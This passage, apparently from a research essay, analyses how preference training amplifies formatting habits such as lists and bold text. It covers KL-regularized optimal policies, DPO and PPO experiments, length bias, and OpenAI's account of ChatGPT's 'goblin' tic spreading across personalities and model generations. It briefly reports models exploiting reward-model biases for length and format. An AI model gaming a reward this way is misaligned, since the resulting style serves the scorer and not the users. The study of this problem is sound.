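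If the content scores varied much less, the same formatting bonus would decide many more of the selections. Formatting is therefore likely to have the most influence on easy questions, where the sampled answers are about equally good, and less on hard ones where some answers are plainly wrong.

Shapira and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for best-of-n selection. The change in a feature's average is n times its covariance with U^(n−1), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. Only an answer's rank matters, so doubling every score would change nothing, whereas in the KL calculation it would have the same effect as halving β. The best-of-n formula also describes the selection itself, so it doesn't assume that any training has reached its best possible result.

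### Preference collapse

As β approaches zero, the power 1/β grows without limit and the policy concentrates on the answer with the highest reward. Xiao and colleagues give an example with two answers, one of which 51% of raters prefer. With no penalty for leaving the reference model, the best policy gives that answer every time. Likewise, if every plain answer has a list version that scores even slightly higher, the share of answers with lists rises from 20% to 100%.

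They use the term preference collapse for cases where a minority preference practically disappears. The cause they emphasize most is the KL penalty itself. If the reference model gives one of two answers nearly all the probability, the penalty tends to make the trained policy do the same, even if raters prefer the other. They treat a small β separately and calculate that, if the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β = 0.1, any preference above 70% leads to a share above 99%. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-training methods, use the term for the case with no KL penalty.

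For lists, the small-β case is more relevant, because the calculation for formatting depends on how often the model writes any list, not on the probability of a particular list. A model can give every individual list a minute probability and still write a list in 20% of its answers. Xiao and colleagues found large probability gaps between individual texts. When they sampled two answers to the same prompt from small language models, the reference model usually assigned one a vastly higher probability than the other. They suspect that length is part of the reason, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks as the answer gets longer.

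An extreme enough starting share can still prevent amplification. Under the formula, a model that never writes lists will never start, because any factor times zero is zero. If it writes them in one answer per thousand, a 55% preference raises the share to only 0.7% at β = 0.1 and about 5% at β = 0.05. A model that already uses lists in 95% of answers would rise about four points, to 99.3%. These rises are small because s(1 − s) is close to zero in both cases.

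The example answers used in SFT therefore matter, because they largely determine how common a habit is when optimization begins. But at a very small β, such as 0.01, the odds grow by a factor of about 500 million, enough to make even a one-in-a-thousand habit almost universal. Training may not get that far, because a method such as PPO has to generate a list before it can reward one.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

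The formula describes the best possible policy, which a real training run may not reach. Xiao and colleagues explicitly assume that the network can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the best one. The second assumption is very demanding at β = 0.1. If content scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy's average score is ten standard deviations above the starting model's. Answers that good would be so rare in the starting model's output that nobody could expect to find one by sampling, so training presumably stops far short of that point.

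If Zhang and colleagues are right that format is easier to change than content, a policy could come close to its calculated share of lists while its content is still far from the calculated best. The formula doesn't show whether format or content changes first.

A DPO run could end up with more lists than the formula predicts, or with fewer if developers stop it early. Raheja and Pochhi explain that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the final solution and doesn't restrain the policy during training, which makes overfitting easier. They also say DPO tends to overfit when preferences are deterministic. A preference dataset often has one label per pair, so agreement within each pair looks like 100%, and with p = 1 the formula gives infinite odds at any β. The 55% agreement appears only when the model generalizes across many pairs. Xiao and colleagues think early stopping can reduce the bias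 but not remove it, because the policy is still moving toward the same biased solution.

The size of the bonus is also uncertain, because the worked example assumes that the reward model's margins are accurate and the matched-pair tests didn't measure margins. At β = 0.1, lists would reach 93% if the bonus were 0.4 instead of 0.2, but only 23% if it were 0.02. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a β other than 1 may sometimes correct a badly scaled reward, in which case β would distort the results only slightly. But a β of 0.1 is the right correction only if the margins are ten times too small. Xiao and colleagues also say that reward models typically overfit their training data, and overfitting more often makes margins too large.

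Assuming the same bonus for every prompt is also a simplification. Suppose raters choose lists 75% of the time on half of the prompts and 35% of the time on the other half. The average is still 55%. If the reward model learns the difference, then at β = 0.1 the best policy uses lists in more than 99.9% of answers to the first group and about 0.05% of answers to the second. Lists appear in half of all answers, but the assistant follows a strict rule for when to use them, not one uniform style. Strong optimization exaggerates whatever preferences the reward model has learned, so a uniform style requires a bonus that favors the same format on most prompts.

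Finally, the example assumes that lists and plain answers have equally good content. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a few exceptional answers reverse the direction of change. In a version of that case for lists, every list has a reward of 0.2 and plain answers have a reward of 0, except for one in a hundred that is excellent and has a reward of 0.8. Lists still have the higher average reward, and at β = 1 their share rises from 20% to 23%. At β = 0.1, however, the exponential gives the excellent plain answers so much weight that lists fall to about 6%. This reversal requires that only plain answers can be exceptional. If one list in a hundred is also exceptional by the same amount, both groups gain equally and lists return to 65%.

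## What happens to formatting in training runs

Zhang and colleagues trained assistants with several of their reward models and counted the formatting before and after. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a finished assistant from Meta that already formats heavily. In one test, it used bold text in 42.8% of its answers and lists in 57.1%.

The assistant wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts. A reward model ranked the five, and the best and worst became a preference pair for DPO. The researchers did this with four reward models. Three were trained on data with added pairs that favoured bold text, lists or both, and the baseline was trained only on data without the tested formatting.

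All four trained assistants used bold text and lists more often than the starting model. Zhang and colleagues plot the rates but don't give exact figures. On their chart, bold text appears in less than roughly 65% of answers and lists in less than roughly 70%.

Surprisingly, lists became more common with the baseline reward model, even though it chose the list in only 51% of matched pairs, which is no detectable preference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing formatted examples from the data isn't enough. One possible reason is that preferred answers in UltraFeedback as a whole averaged 198 words and rejected ones 175, so a reward model could learn to favour longer answers and, with them, lists. Shapira and colleagues' theorem allows for this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the length of the trained assistants' answers, so this explanation can't be checked from the paper.

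They also tried selection without training, using the reward model that favoured both features to pick the best of up to 256 answers from the same assistant. Bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% and lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both rates stayed far below what always picking a formatted answer when one was available would produce, which would be close to 100% if formatting were equally likely on every prompt. Differences in content probably decided most selections, although the assistant may also hardly ever use bold on some prompts.

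### A plainer starting model

To compare training methods, Zhang and colleagues switched to a version of Llama 3 8B that another group, RLHFlow, had trained only on example answers. This model used bold text in 0.37% of its answers and lists in 26.96%. For the main comparison, they used the reward model that favoured both features, which had chosen bold in 83% of matched pairs and lists in 80%.

The researchers divided 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts into three sets of 20,000. In offline DPO, the starting model answered all 60,000 prompts, and training used only those answers. In iterative DPO, the model trained on answers to one set, and the updated model then answered the next set and became the new reference model. PPO and iterative DPO are both online methods, so they keep using fresh answers. The researchers kept the number of requests to the reward model equal for offline and iterative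 training.

| Model | Bold | Lists | Win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 26.96% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.42% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.06% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.76% | 73.6% |

Both online methods, PPO and iterative DPO, produced far more bold text than offline DPO. Only iterative DPO clearly produced more lists, since PPO's lead of 2.1 points could be chance. After its first round, on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO had about as much formatting as offline DPO had after 60,000. Tripling the number of prompts therefore did little by itself, and most of the further increase under iterative DPO seems to come from fresh answers and repeated rounds.

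Bold text became about 70 times as common under iterative DPO, while the share of maths problems solved rose by less than four points and performance on a coding test fell slightly. The win rate more than tripled, but GPT-4 judged the answers, and it tends to favour bold text and lists. The win rate is adjusted only for length, so some of the gain may come from formatting. The answers could also have improved in ways that maths and coding tests don't measure.

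Zhang and colleagues biased the reward model on purpose and never ran this starting model with the baseline reward model, so their experiment can't show how much of the rise the added pairs caused. But their appendix lists two models that other groups trained from the same starting point, using reward models built on larger preference collections, and it doesn't mention planted formatting pairs in those collections. RLHFlow's iterative DPO model used bold text in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.74%. A PPO model from OpenRLHF, an open-source training project, used bold in 7.85% and lists in 57.44%. Ordinary preference data can apparently increase bold text more than the deliberate bias did, and which feature grows most varies from run to run.

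### Why fresh answers speed up the change

A preference pair can teach the model to use bold only if some of the sampled answers contain it. If bold is equally likely on every prompt, a starting rate of 0.37% with five answers per prompt would produce at least one answer with bold for about 1.8% of prompts, or some 1,100 of the 60,000. Once the rate has reached 4.2%, that share would be about 19%, or nearly 3,900 of the next 20,000. The reward model scores many of those answers higher than the alternatives, so the updated model uses bold more often and the next round has still more examples. Offline DPO, by contrast, keeps using answers from the original model however much the policy changes.

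Lists were already common enough, at 27% of answers, that about 79% of prompts would have had at least one among the first five answers. This may be why online training increased bold text much more than lists.

A sounder argument or a missing fact is harder to find in a handful of samples than the formatting a reward model favors, and the reward model also has to recognize it. Zhang and colleagues say this is why online methods exploit a formatting bias so efficiently.

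Updating the reference model between rounds also amplifies the preference, because the KL penalty then limits only how far the policy moves in each round. Under the formula for the best policy, three rounds with the same bonus multiply the odds of a list by the same factor three times, which has the same effect as one round with β a third as large. In the earlier example, where 55% of raters prefer lists and β is 0.1, the share of answers with lists would rise from 20% to 65% after one round, 93% after two and 99% after three.

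Formatting increased more slowly than that in the real run. If every round had multiplied the odds of lists and bold text by as much as offline DPO did, lists would have reached about 80% instead of 55.6%, and bold text about 86% instead of 26.9%. β alone doesn't predict the outcome either. PPO started with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, a tenth of DPO's value, and still ended with less formatting than iterative DPO.

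### Length as the older case

Researchers noticed longer answers after preference training well before they studied bold text. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three kinds of preference data. On WebGPT, a set of questions with human judgments, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, with upvotes as the preferences, it grew from 203 to 257. On RLCD, a set of conversations with synthetic preferences, it grew from 59 to 94.

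They then measured how much of the higher reward came from length. They grouped answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Improvement within a group can't come from answers moving into longer groups. On WebGPT, this improvement accounted for only 2% of the total gain in reward. The figure was 27% for the synthetic conversations and 53% for the technical questions, where answers were already near the length limit and had little room to grow. Zhang and colleagues publish no comparable breakdown for formatting, so we can't tell how much of their models' higher reward came from bold text and lists.

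Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only length and gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen length. This worked about as well as the learned reward model. Simulated raters preferred the resulting WebGPT model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On the synthetic conversations, the figures were 64% and 63%.

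The raters responded to more than length. The longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model learns to be more descriptive as its answers get longer. A reward for lists might likewise change what an answer contains, as the model adds items to fill them.

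The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, yet the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length (0.72 on WebGPT, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Tripling the KL coefficient cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 to 120 tokens but barely affected the other two settings. No change to PPO that trained successfully brought answers back to their original length. Lambert still lists length bias among the challenges of preference training in the September 2026 edition of his textbook.

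### Rewards that only check the answer

A model can settle on one format even when nobody rewards the format. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on maths collections with recognizable styles. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code, each with its own conventions, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. They then trained the models with PPO on school maths problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

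A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three collections was writing almost only TinyGSM-style code before finishing its first pass through the training problems. Its accuracy rose most during the same period. "Format" here means code or prose, not markdown, but the experiment shows how completely one style can displace others.

The formula for the best policy suggests an explanation. Suppose two formats start out equally common, and one gives the right answer 40% of the time and the other 30%. If the model could learn to produce only its correct answers, both formats would survive, at 57% and 43%. But if it can't become more accurate within either format, it can raise its reward only by changing how often it uses each one. The best policy then multiplies the odds of the more accurate format by e^(accuracy gap/β). For a gap of one percentage point, that factor is about 22,000 at β =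 0.001, the lower of two settings that Zhao and colleagues compared, and 2.7 at the higher setting, 0.01. In their experiment, some ordinary-language solutions survived at the higher setting, with similar final accuracy.

But models didn't always converge on the more accurate format. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in TinyGSM's, and it converged on TinyGSM. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model began with a similar mix but converged on OpenMathInstruct1, even though TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start, and its final accuracy was worse. A larger model, with 1 billion parameters, moved towards ordinary language, which had been its least common format. These outcomes would have been hard to predict from the starting rates.

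Smaller habits converged too. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first mixed single and double quotation marks around the descriptive notes in its code, but after PPO it used one kind consistently, even though the choice couldn't affect whether the code gave the right answer. Expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly learns from its own correct answers, produced only a mild shift to one format. Zhao and colleagues think this is because every round restarted from the original model. In Zhang and colleagues' iterative DPO, by contrast, each round built on the last.

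*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about whether format or content changes first. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths with GRPO, a relative of PPO. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Training strengthened features for paragraph breaks, new reasoning steps and the edges of mathematical notation, and it weakened features for the things and units named in the problem. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

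The share of answers in the required wrapper, a set of markers around the final answer, rose from 9% to 53%. Accuracy scored without regard to the wrapper changed much less, though a further 2,000 steps raised it from 30% to 41%. The format therefore changed before reasoning improved, but the training was meant to teach the wrapper, so part of the early change was intended. Du and colleagues also reproduced most of the early gain by artificially strengthening the same features in the untrained model, which supports their view that the features caused it.

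*RLAR* (2026) reports that a format spread to prompts that asked for a different one. One set of maths problems required four hash marks before the final answer, while another required a LaTeX command that draws a box around it. Qwen models trained with three learned reward models used the box for both and scored zero on the problems that required hash marks. *RLAR* also found that models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote answers 30% longer than those from models whose rewards came partly from fixed rules.

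### When training reduces formatting

Further training doesn't always add formatting. In Freeburg's essay test, the instruct version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B used less markdown than the base model. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct put lists in more than half of its answers to everyday requests. The comparison is loose because the models come from different releases, but training may well teach an assistant to format explanations and not essays.

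It is unclear how far these results apply to the largest assistants. Zhang and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their online runs with a 70-billion-parameter model, and no frontier laboratory seems to have published how often its assistant used lists or bold text as training progressed. Anyone could make at least a rough count for a 70-billion-parameter model by giving the same prompts to the copies of Tülu 3 saved before and after its preference training.

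## How a rewarded habit spreads within one company's models

Companies seldom explain how a stylistic habit got into their models, but OpenAI did so in April 2026, after ChatGPT had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collects examples from users, including "ovens are filthy little goblins". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward used in training. The case concerns word choice, so it bears on bullets and bold text only by analogy, but it is the best-documented example of a reward changing answers it was never meant to change.

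### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company investigated the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the company to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't look alarming at the time, since a rare word can still be rare after such an increase.

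The habit may have started earlier, a possibility OpenAI allows for. Ace Linguist (2026), a blogger who searched old chats, thinks the creatures first appeared with GPT-4o, an earlier model, but isn't sure which model wrote some of those chats. If the habit did start earlier, the reward that OpenAI later found may have amplified an existing habit.

Mentions of "goblin" rose much more with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation traced most of them to Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy instructed the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to undercut pretension with playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". By those figures, an average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as an average response from the rest of ChatGPT.

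This concentration doesn't prove that training was responsible. An instruction to be playful might lead any model to mention goblins, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. Better evidence comes from the training itself. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, and it tended to score outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

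Like a skew rate, the 76.2% measures how consistent the preference was, not how strong. OpenAI describes the rewards for creature metaphors as "particularly high" but doesn't say how high. It also doesn't say who or what gave the scores, although Mother Jones describes them as rankings by human evaluators. The outputs differed in more than one word, so the reward may have favoured playful writing in general, which tended to include goblins. Shapira and colleagues' theorem implies that the word would become more common either way.

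### From one personality to the others

OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared in answers written without it. To find out why, OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training, both with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. If the rate doubled with the prompt, for example, it also roughly doubled without it, though presumably from a much lower level.

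Habits can spread across contexts in this way because one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, produces every answer. A personality prompt is just extra text in front of the conversation. A very simplified model shows what this does:

log-odds of using "goblin" = a + b × N

Here N is 1 when the Nerdy prompt is present and 0 when it isn't. When training rewards the word under the Nerdy prompt, raising a has the same effect on the score as raising b, so a standard training step raises both equally. But a also affects every other prompt, so if the log-odds rise by 1.4 with the Nerdy prompt, they rise by 0.7 without it. A rare word then appears about four times as often with the prompt and twice as often without it, even though training didn't reward the word there.

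Training would confine the habit to Nerdy only if something lowered a again, such as answers to other prompts losing points for mentioning goblins. The KL penalty can lower a somewhat if the training run includes other prompts. A real network doesn't divide neatly into a and b, so the part that spreads may be larger or smaller than in this model.

ChatGPT's users saw a much less even spread. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives OpenAI's figures for the change in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

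| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell |

Mentions became about 40 times as common under Nerdy but only 1.6 times as common under the default personality. OpenAI doesn't explain why the growth was so similar in training and so different in use. The training comparison follows samples from training, whereas the comparison in use is between two finished models that may differ in many other ways. Still, the habit apparently did transfer, most strongly between similar contexts. To judge by the personalities' names, it grew most where the style was closest to Nerdy and shrank where users had asked for something brisk or formal.

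Lists depend less on shared weights to spread, because a general reward model scores answers to every kind of prompt and can give lists a bonus on all of them. Shared weights matter more for requests where raters would prefer a paragraph. If training heavily rewards lists in answers about software, some of that habit could carry over to answers about personal problems, even if lists earn no reward there. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for formatting.

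### From one model to the next

A habit can also pass to a later model through training data, in what OpenAI describes as a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a tic such as "goblin". The model then produces the tic more often in the samples it generates during training. When developers reuse those samples for supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on them becomes even more likely to produce the tic.

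A habit can spread much further through reuse of a model's answers as training data than through shared weights. Even if a developer discarded the old model, started again from a freshly pretrained one and stopped using the faulty reward, the new model could still learn the habit from the old model's answers.

OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were similar tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

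OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4, and the use of creature words in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. GPT-5.5 launched without Nerdy but still used these words more than GPT-5.4 did without it, because GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Retiring a personality removes its prompt, but not the habits a model has already learned or the examples already in its training data.

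OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from reused examples. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward was still active while GPT-5.5 was training. If it was, GPT-5.5 could have learned the habit directly from the reward, whatever was in its SFT data. OpenAI could separate the two causes by training one copy of the model with the creature examples and one without, but it reports no such test.

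To fix the habit, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out training examples containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, and employees noticed that it mentioned goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction in Codex never to talk about goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request. Mother Jones credits Wired with first reporting the instruction, the day before OpenAI published its explanation.

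PC Gamer calls the instruction a "band aid solution" that leaves the root cause alone. That is fair for GPT-5.5, because the instruction suppressed the habit without removing it. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the instruction's lines about goblins, for people who want the goblins back. But the changes to the reward and the data address the root cause for later models.

The same repair would work less well for lists. A developer can delete nearly every stray mention of goblins from the training data without losing anything useful, but an assistant trained without any lists would be worse at recipes and installation instructions.

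### What repeated reuse could do to lists

The formula for the best policy gives an idea of how fast a formatting habit could grow over several generations. Take a model that uses lists in 5% of its answers, and keep the earlier example's 55% preference and β of 0.1, which multiply the odds of a list by about 7.44 in each round. If each round starts from the last round's model, then

5% → 28% → 74% → 96%

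The first round adds 23 percentage points and the second adds 46, although the raters' preference never changes. A developer who looked only at the first new model might think lists were still a minority habit and not worth worrying about. A β of 0.1 is the mildest setting in the range that Slocum and colleagues call typical.

But this calculation assumes that every round reaches the best possible policy, that the bonus for lists is the same on every prompt, and that nobody at the company intervenes. It also assumes that each model passes its full rate of list use on to the next. That is realistic when a company keeps training the same model. When it starts from a new base model, the habit passes on only through the training examples, many of which may come from elsewhere.

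The table shows the results of changing this last assumption. The first column gives the source of the examples that set each new model's starting habit. Of any examples from elsewhere, 5% contain lists. Each figure is the share of answers with lists after preference training.

| Examples for the next model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None from the last model | 28% | 28% | 28% |
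| Half from the last model | 28% | 60% | 78% |
| All from the last model | 28% | 74% | 96% |
| All from the last model, best of 16 | 28% | 80% | 98% |

If no examples are reused, the habit returns to the same level in every generation. When half the examples are reused, it grows but levels off at about 86%, because the plainer examples lower each generation's starting share.

In the last row, the developer reuses only outputs that pass a best-of-16 filter. If the reward model gives lists a bonus, the filter applies the same preference a second time, before the next round of preference training. Under the earlier assumptions for best-of-16, the filter raises the share of lists in the reused examples from 28% to about 36%, so the second round ends at 80% instead of 74%.

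That is a fairly small addition, but the filter could add far more on easy prompts. If format decided every selection, keeping the best of only four answers would raise the share with lists from 28% to 73%. But a filter that checks only whether the final answer is correct adds no lists unless answers with lists are correct more often.

Real growth may well be slower than the table suggests, as it was over the three rounds of Zhang and colleagues' iterative DPO. One habit can also shrink from one generation of a company's models to the next while another persists. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), published by the marketing firm Graphite, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes, probably the best-known sign of AI writing, 88% less often than human writers did before ChatGPT. It also found that Astra talks 12 times as often as human writers do about what things aren't.

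### How well the account holds up

OpenAI investigated itself, and outsiders can't inspect the rewards or the training data, but they can check the outputs. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post, quotes Arena as confirming the habit with a plot of creature words in successive GPT models, and as saying that it didn't instruct GPT-5.5 to avoid them. This supports OpenAI's claim that the habit was real and also appeared outside OpenAI's own products, but it can't confirm the cause.

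The post's writer then spent about an hour trying to get GPT-5.5 to mention goblins and mostly failed. The writer asked ten times for a creature starting with G, and the model answered "giraffe" every time. The writer also asked ten times what it would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, and it never mentioned goblins. The writer took this as evidence against the theory that goblins were a by-product of preference training.

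The test was too small to support that. The habit OpenAI describes showed up in metaphors, and a request for a single word leaves no room for one. Ten attempts are also too few to reliably detect a rare habit. If a habit appears in 1% of answers, a set of ten answers will not include it about 90% of the time. Checking an assistant's formatting with a handful of questions has the same problem.

Other developers have published less about the origins of their models' habits. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed eight developers' current models up to 1 October 2026. The closest parallel they describe involves repeated actions rather than a repeated style. In September, Xiaomi diagnosed why its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model kept repeating tool calls (requests to outside programs), and it had already replaced the model with a corrected version under the same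 name. On its release page for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic responds to complaints about opaque phrasing and jargon and says that answers now give the main point earlier, but it does not explain what caused the problem.

No laboratory appears to have published an account like OpenAI's for bullets or bold text, perhaps partly because formatting habits attract less attention. *the goblins are the paperclips*, a forum essay from May 2026, argues that people noticed the goblins only because they can be found by searching for one noun, and that a formatting bias would be harder to spot.

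Bulleted lists are as easy to count as goblins, but it is harder to decide which ones don't belong. A goblin in an answer about ovens is obviously out of place, while a list in the same answer might be useful. Wu and colleagues suggest measuring both how many answers contain a pattern and how many contain it where a reader judges it unnecessary or inappropriate. The two numbers would be nearly the same for goblins but could be far apart for lists. A company that tracked only the first number couldn't tell whether its assistant had started overusing lists or its users had started asking for more things that suit them, such as recipes.

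## How the style passes from one company's models to another's

Developers often use other companies' models to train their assistants, so a formatting habit can spread from one company's models to another's. They may train a new assistant on another model's answers, or have another model judge the new assistant's answers. They also collect web pages that assistants wrote, often without knowing it. An assistant trained on another model's answers learns to use lists about as often as that model does. When the other model acts as a judge and gives higher scores to answers with lists, the new assistant can learn to use lists much more often than the judge does.

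### Training on another model's answers

In 2023, several groups cheaply built chat assistants by training them on the output of OpenAI's models. Stanford trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, and Vicuna was trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Both projects fine-tuned Meta's Llama models and needed only the text from OpenAI's models, not their weights.

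SFT on such answers also copies their formatting. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) describes the goal of SFT as matching the model's output distribution to that of the data, token by token. As with a reward model fitted to its raters' choices, the training penalty is lowest when the student uses lists as often as the teacher, so copying alone reproduces the teacher's rate without raising it. If the teacher uses lists 80% of the time, the student moves towards 80% and stops there, because a higher rate would increase the penalty on the teacher's plain answers. If half the examples come from that teacher and half from one that uses lists 5% of the time, the student ends up near 42.5%.

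The settings used to generate answers can alter this a little. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens more likely by raising their odds to the power of 1 divided by the temperature. Huang and colleagues tested their models at 0.6. If a single token decides whether an answer has a list, that setting turns a learned rate of 80% into about 91%, and a rate of 20% into about 9%. It therefore strengthens only habits that would already appear in more than half of answers.

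A student model needs few examples to learn a format. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and reported that the model learned particular response formats from a handful of them. A likely reason is repetition. The same layout can appear in hundreds of training examples, while a given fact may appear in only one, and each of those hundreds trains the student to use that layout.

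The best-known study of the early imitation models is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's confident style much better than its accuracy, and had closed little or none of the gap in ability except on tasks that the copied data covered well.

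The researchers also measured the use of lists. As the amount of copied data grew, the students became more likely to use a list where ChatGPT had used one, until they did so nearly as often as a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. This is close to the matching that SFT aims for, and it shows that the students learned when ChatGPT used lists as well as how often. The finding about ability holds less well today, since students that learn from current reasoning models do gain real skill.

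### Borrowing another model's judgment

A model judge can pass on a preference for lists even if the student model is never trained on the judge's writing. UltraFeedback is a public dataset that includes GPT-4's assessments, so any developer can train a reward model on them. The reward model learns what GPT-4 tended to favour, including formatting if GPT-4 gave it weight, as it did in most of the tests described earlier. The developer's assistant then writes its own answers, and training reinforces the ones the reward model scores highly.

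Zhang and colleagues' training runs were almost a pure case of this, because the reward models learned from UltraFeedback while the assistants trained only on their own answers.

Training on a model's judgments can change a student's style much more than training on its answers. For example, a judge might use lists in 30% of its own answers but pick the answer with a list 60% of the time when the content is equal. A student that copies the judge's answers ends up at 30%. If a student starts at 20% and the judge only labels its answers, the formula for the best policy takes it to 93.5% at β = 0.1. The student would then use lists about three times as often as the judge, so a developer who compared the two models' answers might not suspect a connection.

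Developers often combine copying and judging. When they run DPO directly on UltraFeedback, they train the student to make the preferred answers more likely, and other models wrote those answers. The student therefore learns from both those models and the judge, and its own answers don't show how much came from each.

News reports sometimes use "distillation" for both practices. *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, a Reuters story in The News, defines it as having an established model evaluate a newer model's answers, which is judging. The distinction matters here because only judging tends to raise the rate of formatting.

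### Assistant-written pages in pretraining data

People publish a lot of what assistants write, and developers collect some of it when they gather web text for pretraining. Suppose people use lists in 10% of the explanations they write online, assistants use them in 70%, and assistants wrote a tenth of the explanations collected. Then 16% of all the explanations have lists. A base model that learned this average would use lists only slightly more often than one trained on human writing alone.

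Base models predict each text from its context rather than learning a single average, and a question followed by a helpful reply looks very much like a published chat with an assistant. If assistants wrote half of the pages of that kind, a list would follow the question in 40% of cases. A developer who turns the base model into an assistant uses this same question-and-reply form, so the habit would show up in the new assistant's replies.

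Quality filters, which tend to favour technical writing, could raise the share further. If a filter kept pages with lists twice as often as pages without them, the 16% would become about 28%. But software that extracts text from web pages may discard bullets and bold type, so the model would learn an assistant's wording without its layout.

These shares are all invented, because nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Later fine-tuning can also override what the base model learned. The web is therefore the least certain way the style could spread, though also the hardest for a developer to avoid.

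Some developers may deliberately include assistant text in pretraining. The Center for a New American Security notes in a June 2026 paper on unauthorized copying that distillation can supply several parts of the training process (CNAS, 2026).

### A copied habit meets a weak preference

Copying has its largest effect when preference training follows it. Two students might go through the preference training from the earlier examples, in which a 55% preference for lists multiplies the odds of a list by 7.44. One learned from plain examples and starts with lists in 5% of its answers. The other copied a heavily formatted teacher and starts with lists in 80%.

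The plain student ends near 28%, as before. The other student's odds rise from 4 to 29.8, so it ends near 97%, about where the plain student would be after three rounds.

Even if only a tenth of the plain student's examples came from the heavily formatted teacher, the student would use lists in 12.5% of its answers before preference training and about 52% afterward, nearly twice the final rate without those examples. A developer could easily overlook this effect before preference training, because a student that uses lists in one answer out of eight still looks plain.

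A developer can also raise the share of answers with lists before preference training by filtering the copied answers. If 80% of the teacher's answers have lists, about 85% of those kept by the best-of-16 filter from the earlier examples would have them.

The example also shows why it is hard to say which cause matters more. Preference training adds 17 percentage points for the student that copied and 23 for the plain one, but in log-odds both rise by the same amount, about 2. The log-odds gap between the two students therefore stays the same, and under the formula, identical preference training never erases a difference that SFT created.

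### The disputes over unauthorized distillation

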